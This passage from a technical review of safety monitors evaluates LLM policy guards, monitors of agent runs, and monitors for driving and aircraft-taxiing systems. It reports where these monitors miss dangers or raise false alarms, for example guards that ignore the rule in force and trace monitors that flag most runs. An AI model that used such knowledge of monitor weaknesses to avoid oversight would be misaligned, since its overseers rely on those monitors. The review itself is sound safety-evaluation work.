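| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| The researchers' probe, on three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe retrained on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, one-word verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| The same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

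Random guessing would get all four answers right in 1 set out of 16, or 6.25%. Most detectors did worse because a detector that ignores the rule gives each account, retail or institutional, the same verdict under both rules. It is therefore right once and wrong once on each account, so it always gets exactly two of the four answers right.

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard could not have passed, because they use fixed safety categories and never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard receives it, so its failure is more informative. In 182 violations it had flagged, the researchers replaced the violated rule with the one that permits the same situation, and only 7.1% of the verdicts changed. Yet the monitor cited the correct rule in its list 91–95% of the time, so an engineer who reads the citation might reasonably believe that the verdict depends on that rule.

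The judge's result is much weaker evidence than the results in the other rows, which are based on 800 cases. It comes from a sample of 40 sets, with one prompt and one random seed. The 74.4% figure corresponds to 29 of 39 sets, so one set apparently dropped out, and the 95% interval runs from 59% to 85%. The judge also used far more computation when it reasoned than when it gave a one-word verdict. The comparison shows that the test can be solved, but not that step-by-step reasoning is necessary or would be enough elsewhere. All the cases also depend on a numerical limit, while many real rules depend on terms such as "reasonable" or "necessary".

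The detectors that fail do so when the rule in force differs from what usually sounds wrong. They miss violations that sound harmless and flag permitted acts that sound bad, so their accuracy falls as such cases become more common.

### State machines learned from agent records

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) turns the records of many agent runs into one small state diagram. Each kind of action, such as "search" or "edit", becomes a state, and an arrow goes from one state to another if the second action followed the first in some run. A run that goes search, edit, search becomes a loop between two states. The diagrams for twelve public collections of runs had 7 to 43 states.

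A monitor then follows a new run through the machine and warns if the agent loops too much or visits too few different states. Its reported F1 is 0.904 on SWE-agent, a collection of software repair runs, and 0.776 on the airline part of tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. These two results mean very different things. The third and last columns of this table were calculated from the published figures.

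| Runs | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Precision | F1 | F1 if every run is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 95.5% | 84% | 85.9% | 0.904 | 0.914 |
| tau2-bench, airline | 79.2% | 37% | 76.0% | 0.776 | 0.75 |
| tau2-bench, retail | 60.0% | 65% | 31.0% | 0.409 | 0.49 |
| SWE-smith | 100% | about 100% | 16.0% | 0.276 | 0.276 |

Cho and colleagues point out that a monitor that flags every SWE-agent run would score 0.914, because about 84% of those runs fail. Their own monitor scores slightly less and flags most of the successful runs. It also flags nearly every run in SWE-smith, another set of coding runs. The airline result is the only one that beats flagging everything.

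Cho and colleagues attribute the over-warning to machines too coarse to separate different kinds of failure. That fits SWE-smith, whose machine has 10 states, but not the retail runs, whose machine has 19 states, one more than the airline machine. The study's loop counts offer a better explanation. Failing runs contain 2.2 times as many loops as successful ones on SWE-agent, but only 1.03 times as many in retail, so looping barely helps predict failure there. On WebArena, where agents use websites, failing runs loop less than successful ones, so a rule against looping would mostly flag the wrong runs. Engineers should therefore record task type as a scenario parameter for any monitor of this kind.

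### Seven readable rules

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also monitors a software repair agent, but with learned rules that a person can read. A language model proposed warning signs such as tool errors and repeated actions. Varying the signs' thresholds and time windows gave 5,356 yes-or-no conditions. A search over 180 runs then combined ten of these conditions into seven rules. The monitor fires at any step where at least one rule holds, such as "at least 8 repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps".

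A single firing doesn't stop the agent. The monitor keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

exp(λX) / (1 − p + p × exp(λ))

where X is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if not, p = 0.78 and λ ≈ 0.328. A step with a firing multiplies the evidence by 1.065, and a step without one multiplies it by 0.768. The monitor stops the agent when the evidence reaches 100, but not before step 50.

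These numbers are enough to identify a failure region without any testing. Even if the monitor fires at every step, the evidence takes 73 steps to reach 100, so the monitor misses every failing run shorter than 73 steps.

On 120 new tasks, it stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones:

| Result | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 29.6% | 21% to 40% |
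| Successful runs stopped | 13.6% | 3% to 35% |

This used 34% fewer tokens. However, there were only 22 successful runs, so the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. The monitor catches far fewer failures than the state machine did on SWE-agent, but it also interrupts far fewer successes. The two studies used different agents, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Readable rules make a false alarm easier to investigate. In one of the three false alarms, the agent had correctly changed a default file permission, but two rules kept firing. One of them fires when the agent has not repeated itself much, which is little reason to suspect a problem. An engineer can notice this by reading the rule, then test whether the monitor works better without it.

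Chen and colleagues also proved limits on false alarms and misses, and checked the proofs by computer. The limits assume that new runs resemble earlier runs with the same outcome, success or failure, and that the learned rules behave similarly when the training runs change slightly. Like the error bounds for a tree's leaves, they apply only to the average over each group.

### Why coverage is harder to judge

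Engineers who test a driving monitor can start from standard lists of road types and weather, but there is no agreed list for text. Abdullahi and colleagues sort their cases by country, domain and theme, while Zhao and colleagues sort theirs by the regulations of each jurisdiction. Both vary the language, but the only language they have in common is English, and Africa alone has more than 2,000 languages. Coverage scores therefore depend on the chosen categories even more than they do for vehicles, and two teams' scores are rarely comparable.

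Real examples of serious harm are also scarce. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of dangerous cases in each combination of language and topic, engineers would need 299 such cases per combination, and the monitor would have to catch them all. Both agent studies avoid this shortage by mostly predicting whether a task fails, which is common but usually not dangerous. Only one of the datasets that Cho and colleagues used has safety labels.

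Most benchmark builders instead have language models write the harmful examples. Zhao and colleagues also had five models label the examples and kept only those on which at least four agreed, which probably removed many of the borderline examples that are hardest for a monitor. In a sample, people agreed with the final labels 81.6% of the time. With so many labels open to dispute, a measured miss rate of a few percent may reflect disputed labels more than failures of the monitor.

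The wording of generated text can also reveal the correct label. Sadhu and colleagues found that in four of seven public compliance benchmarks, a word-based model given only the rule or only the case could predict most labels. They attribute this to writers deciding the verdict first, then tending to choose words that fit it. The UK AI Security Institute found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the testers produced the test cases. Engineers should therefore record the origin of each case as a scenario parameter and report results separately for each origin. They should also keep any real incidents, however few, out of training and use them as a separate test.

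## Acting on failure regions, and how they move

Once engineers have confirmed a failure region, they can collect more training data there, exclude it from the operational design domain (ODD), or switch to a safer controller or a person whenever the system enters it. Each response changes the system, which can then fail in different places.

### What each response needs and costs

| Response | What the system must measure in operation | Cost in availability |
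|---|---|---|
| Retrain on data from the region | Nothing new | None directly, but the new monitor may raise more false alarms |
| Exclude the region | Its conditions, before the start and during the run | All operation in the region |
| Switch controller or hand over | Its conditions, continuously and early enough to switch safely | Slower operation in the region, plus needless switches |

In the running example, the monitor misses 200 of 10,000 dangers, and 160 of those misses occur on cloudy afternoons. Suppose 6% of taxi runs take place on such afternoons. Cancelling those runs would remove 80% of the misses, whereas cancelling 6% of runs at random would remove about 6%.

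This assumes that the aircraft can tell when an afternoon is cloudy. If it recognises only three in four of these runs, 40 of the 160 misses remain. If it also mistakes 5% of all other runs for cloudy afternoons, the share of runs given up rises to 9%. Conditions can also change during a run. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) notes that engineers use the ODD to detect when the permitted conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. A taxiing aircraft can do this by stopping, but one that is about to land cannot.

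When a person is the fallback, engineers must decide how much work to hand over. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) plots the reduction in a driving model's failures against the share of time a human drives. Engineers could draw the same curve for failure regions, starting with the region with the most misses per hour of operation. The study predicts failures two seconds ahead, which is less than the three seconds Sharifi and colleagues allow for a person to take over.

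None of this helps much if the low scores come from false alarms, as they probably did for the real taxiing monitor on cloudy afternoons. Switching controllers in those conditions would reduce availability and prevent almost no misses. Using a less pessimistic forecast percentile there would make more sense, provided tests show that misses remain rare.

### Retraining on the failures

Most of the evidence on targeted retraining concerns monitored components. HUDD and SAFE, which cluster a network's failure images, also use the clusters to choose new training data. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) describes HUDD's procedure:

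1. Collect a large pool of new, unlabelled images.
2. Assign the most similar new images to each cluster of failures, in proportion to the cluster's size.
3. Label only these images.
4. Duplicate images in the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, so that rare causes of failure get as much weight as common ones.
5. Retrain the network, starting from its current weights, on the original training data plus the new images.

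Keeping the original data should protect the network's accuracy on images it already handles well. SAFE works similarly, but selects images near the dense parts of each cluster.

Attaoui and colleagues compared both methods with retraining on randomly chosen new images, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows average accuracy on the test set:

| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
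|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

For four of the six networks, retraining on random images achieved 84% to 96% of SAFE's improvement, so most of the benefit came from having more data. Targeting still helped, as networks retrained with SAFE made 10% to 52% fewer errors than those retrained on random images. For facial landmarks, part of the difference may come from SAFE's larger set of labelled images (659, against 502 for the random method).

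The comparison also favours targeting, because both methods selected images that resembled failures in the test set, and accuracy was then measured on that same test set. The advantage could be smaller on new images.

Neither study reports whether errors increased outside the targeted clusters. Overall accuracy can hide such an increase. For gaze direction, SAFE reduced errors from 5,371 to about 4,320 in 132,630 test images. It could have done this by correcting 1,050 errors and causing none, or by correcting 2,050 and causing 1,000. New data can make a network less accurate, since retraining the gaze network on random images added about 200 errors.

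Retraining also improved a network that guides a taxiing aircraft. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* reports that after one round of finding failures, diagnosing them and retraining, the aircraft met its requirement in 86% of runs, up from 55%. The researchers consider the remaining 14% failure rate far too high for a safety-critical system. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an expert steps in when the driving agent's own estimate of short-term risk is high. The new data therefore comes mostly from dangerous moments, and engineers don't need a list of failure regions.

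The closest test for monitors is the humanoid robot study, in which targeted sampling reduced misses but may also have made the monitor more cautious. A better test would run the old and new monitors on the same unseen scenarios and count, in each region, the dangers that only the old monitor missed and those that only the new one missed. Suppose retraining cuts misses on cloudy afternoons from 160 to 60 but raises misses in all other conditions from 40 to 80. The total falls from 200 to 140, but an airport that never operates on cloudy afternoons would have twice as many misses as before.

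### Learning the permitted conditions

Instead of writing the limits on operation by hand, engineers can learn them from simulations. The result is itself a learned safety monitor. Torfah and colleagues built one for a taxiing aircraft from 500 simulated runs:

1. **Choose the inputs.** They kept only what the aircraft can observe reliably in operation, such as the weather and the time of day. They advise against using the camera image or the network's output, since the monitor is supposed to check whether those can be trusted.
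2. **Label each moment** by whether the aircraft stayed close enough to the centreline shortly afterwards.
3. **Resolve contradictions.** The same inputs can precede both safe and unsafe outcomes. Engineers can treat all such cases as unsafe, which is cautious, or average the outcomes.
4. **Fit a decision tree** that gives more weight to missed dangers than to false alarms.

The first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It warned mainly between 12:00 and 18:00 in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. But in many runs the aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where black skid marks covered the centreline. This stretch was a failure region of the monitor, which could not warn there because its inputs included no information about the skid marks.

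Torfah and colleagues then added skid marks as an input and let the monitor use the last ten time steps. The monitor switched to the safe controller after ten steps on skid marks, and back to the network once the aircraft had passed them. Switching back matters because otherwise one short bad stretch would keep the network out of use for the rest of the run.

Example runs illustrate both monitors, but no miss or false alarm rates are given. The safe controller was a simple program that imitated a human, so the experiment did not test whether a person could take over in time. A real aircraft would also need a way to detect skid marks without relying on the network, perhaps from a map of the runway.

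### Choosing among several controllers

Switching costs less availability if there is another good controller to switch to. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, train a monitor that chooses among several learned controllers according to the context, meaning conditions such as weather, road type and the distance to the car ahead. For controller c in context ξ, it estimates the probability of a safety violation as

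P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ_c · ξ))

where θ_c is a list of learned weights. The monitor picks the controller with the lowest estimate. If even that estimate exceeds a limit ε, it switches to a slow but safe fallback. With estimates of 12%, 4% and 30% for three controllers, it would choose the second if ε were 5%, and the fallback if ε were 3%.

Training uses a contextual bandit, a method that learns which option works best in which situation by trying them:

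1. Draw many contexts, and find the pair of context and controller whose estimate is most uncertain.
2. Simulate that pair and record whether a violation occurs.
3. Add the result to the data, and refit the weights at regular intervals.
4. Repeat for T rounds.

The statistical guarantee bounds the regret, which is the gap between the chosen controller's violation probability and the best controller's, in the context where that gap is largest. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues proved that the regret shrinks at least as fast as log(T)/√T, up to a constant factor, where T is the number of rounds. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 rounds reduces the bound by 40%.

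The guarantee does not make the vehicle safe. If every controller fails half the time in heavy rain, a monitor with zero regret still picks one that fails half the time, unless it uses the fallback. The proof also assumes that the formula above describes the true probabilities. If the formula gives time of day and starting side separate weights, for example, it cannot represent an aircraft that fails only when it starts on the sunny side of the centreline. Engineers can add combinations of these variables to the context, or let a neural network compute its features.

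The researchers tested the method in CARLA on two tasks: keeping in lane, and driving among cars and pedestrians without leaving the lane or crashing. They trained 15 controllers per task and learned each monitor in 1,000 rounds. The results depended on how specialised the controllers were:

- **Each controller trained in a different context, and tested in those contexts.** Averaging the controllers' outputs led to violations in more than half of the lane-keeping runs and almost 90% of the traffic runs. Choosing one controller by context raised the share of safe runs by around 30 points, even without the fallback.
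- **The same controllers, tested in all contexts.** Without the fallback, every method failed in more than half of the runs.
- **All controllers trained in all contexts.** For lane keeping, averaging was slightly better than choosing, unless the monitor could also use the fallback.

Using the fallback increased safety further but caused needless switches. With specialised controllers and a needless switch rate of up to 30%, at most 80% of lane-keeping runs and 70% of traffic runs were safe. The averaging method had no fallback, so it can be compared fairly only with the results without one. Having more controllers reduced needless switches at the same confidence limit, because the monitor more often found a controller that met the limit.

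### When a better controller makes the vehicle less safe

Developers often update a monitored component without changing its monitor. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether developers can measure the monitor's recall once, then multiply the resulting miss rate by each new component's danger rate to estimate the rate of undetected dangers.

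They trained a neural network to drive a car in CARLA and saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. All five versions used the same safety monitor, a conventional program rather than a learned one, which tracked obstacles with laser measurements and braked if the car came too close to one for its speed. Each version of the network drove 2,400 scenarios: 150 starting points at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

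The researchers then replayed every run with the monitor. They let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, because braking on an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the danger. They counted any earlier warnings as false alarms.

C2 and C5 were the safest versions without the monitor. The table compares them:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 and C5 | Crashes prevented, C2 and C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 and C5 |
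|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50, 0.29 | 76%, 57% | 0.120, 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48, 0.32 | 73%, 54% | 0.130, 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69, 0.51 | 75%, 60% | 0.173, 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74, 0.55 | 74%, 60% | 0.192, 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, C5 was safer than C2 without the monitor but less safe with it. With twice as many vehicles, the extra training reduced crashes by 26% without the monitor but increased them by 18% with it. Combining C5's own crash rate with the monitor's performance on C2 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the true figure was 0.174.

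The monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes at all four levels, so that drop is probably not due to chance. The increase in the vehicle's crashes is less certain. The study gives no crash counts, but if each run had at most one crash, the 18% increase alone could be due to chance. The average increase over all four levels, 13%, would be at most about 2.4 standard errors.

Terrosi and colleagues claim only to prove that the effect can occur, and they don't estimate how often it does. The car was still very unsafe, crashing about once every two or three kilometres without the monitor, and all five versions came from a single course of training. The vehicle did improve over the whole course, since C5 crashed less than C1 when both had the monitor. The set-up also left out crashes that the monitor might cause, such as by braking hard in front of another car.

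### How the effect arises

Let d_k be the number of dangers that the component causes in condition k, and m_k the monitor's miss rate there. The number of missed dangers is

d₁m₁ + d₂m₂ + …

In the running example, the monitor misses 40% of dangers on cloudy afternoons and 0.4% elsewhere. Suppose the current network causes 10,000 dangers in 100,000 taxi runs, and engineers train two possible replacements without changing the monitor:

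| Network | Dangers on cloudy afternoons | Other dangers | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 400 | 9,600 | 198 | 2.0% |
| Replacement A | 400 | 2,400 | 170 | 6.1% |
| Replacement B | 600 | 2,400 | 250 | 8.3% |

Replacement A removes only dangers that the monitor nearly always catches, so the miss rate triples even though the aircraft becomes safer. Replacement B causes 70% fewer dangers than the current network, but the monitor misses 26% more dangers in total. The monitor is 100 times as likely to miss a danger on a cloudy afternoon as one elsewhere, so one additional cloudy-afternoon danger cancels the benefit of removing 100 others. An engineer who applied the old 2% miss rate to B's 3,000 dangers would expect 60 misses, but there would be 250.

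In this example, the miss rate within each condition stays the same, so the old map of failure regions would still be correct and engineers would only need to count the new dangers. In the driving experiment, however, the share of crashes prevented fell at every level of traffic, so a map that divided scenarios by traffic would have been wrong for C5.

### When to redo the map

How much work engineers have to repeat depends on what changed:

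| Change | What engineers can keep | What they must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, such as a new airport or timetable | Miss rates in narrowly defined regions | The weights, the check against the minimum exposure, and tests in any new conditions |
| Monitor, including its warning threshold | Recorded runs in which the monitor did not intervene | All scores and rules |
| Monitored component | The list of scenarios | All runs, scores and rules |
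| Sensors | The list of scenarios, with the new sensor added to the simulator | All runs, scores and rules, and the check that the system can still recognise each region |

A new monitor is easier to evaluate than a new component because engineers can run it on the recorded data, though they need new recordings if they trained the monitor on the old ones. A new component steers differently, so it encounters situations that the recordings don't contain. Terrosi and colleagues therefore call for assessing the component and monitor together after every change to the component. If the monitor takes the network's estimates as input, as the taxiing monitor does, a new network also changes that input.

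The three responses to a failure region also trigger these rules. Retraining changes the monitor or the component, excluding a region changes the exposure, and switching controllers changes which component is in charge when danger arises.

Repeating all 1,996 runs of the taxiing study after each update would take 111 hours of simulated time. A well-chosen smaller check can catch some problems sooner. Because misses are so rare, engineers would need nearly 70,000 randomly sampled runs of each network to show that replacement B has more misses than the current network. But B also causes danger in 10% of runs on cloudy afternoons, up from 6.7%, and about 550 runs of each network in that region are enough to show this. The smaller check works only for regions engineers have already mapped. If the new component has created a failure region elsewhere, they will find it only by sampling the whole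 scenario space again.
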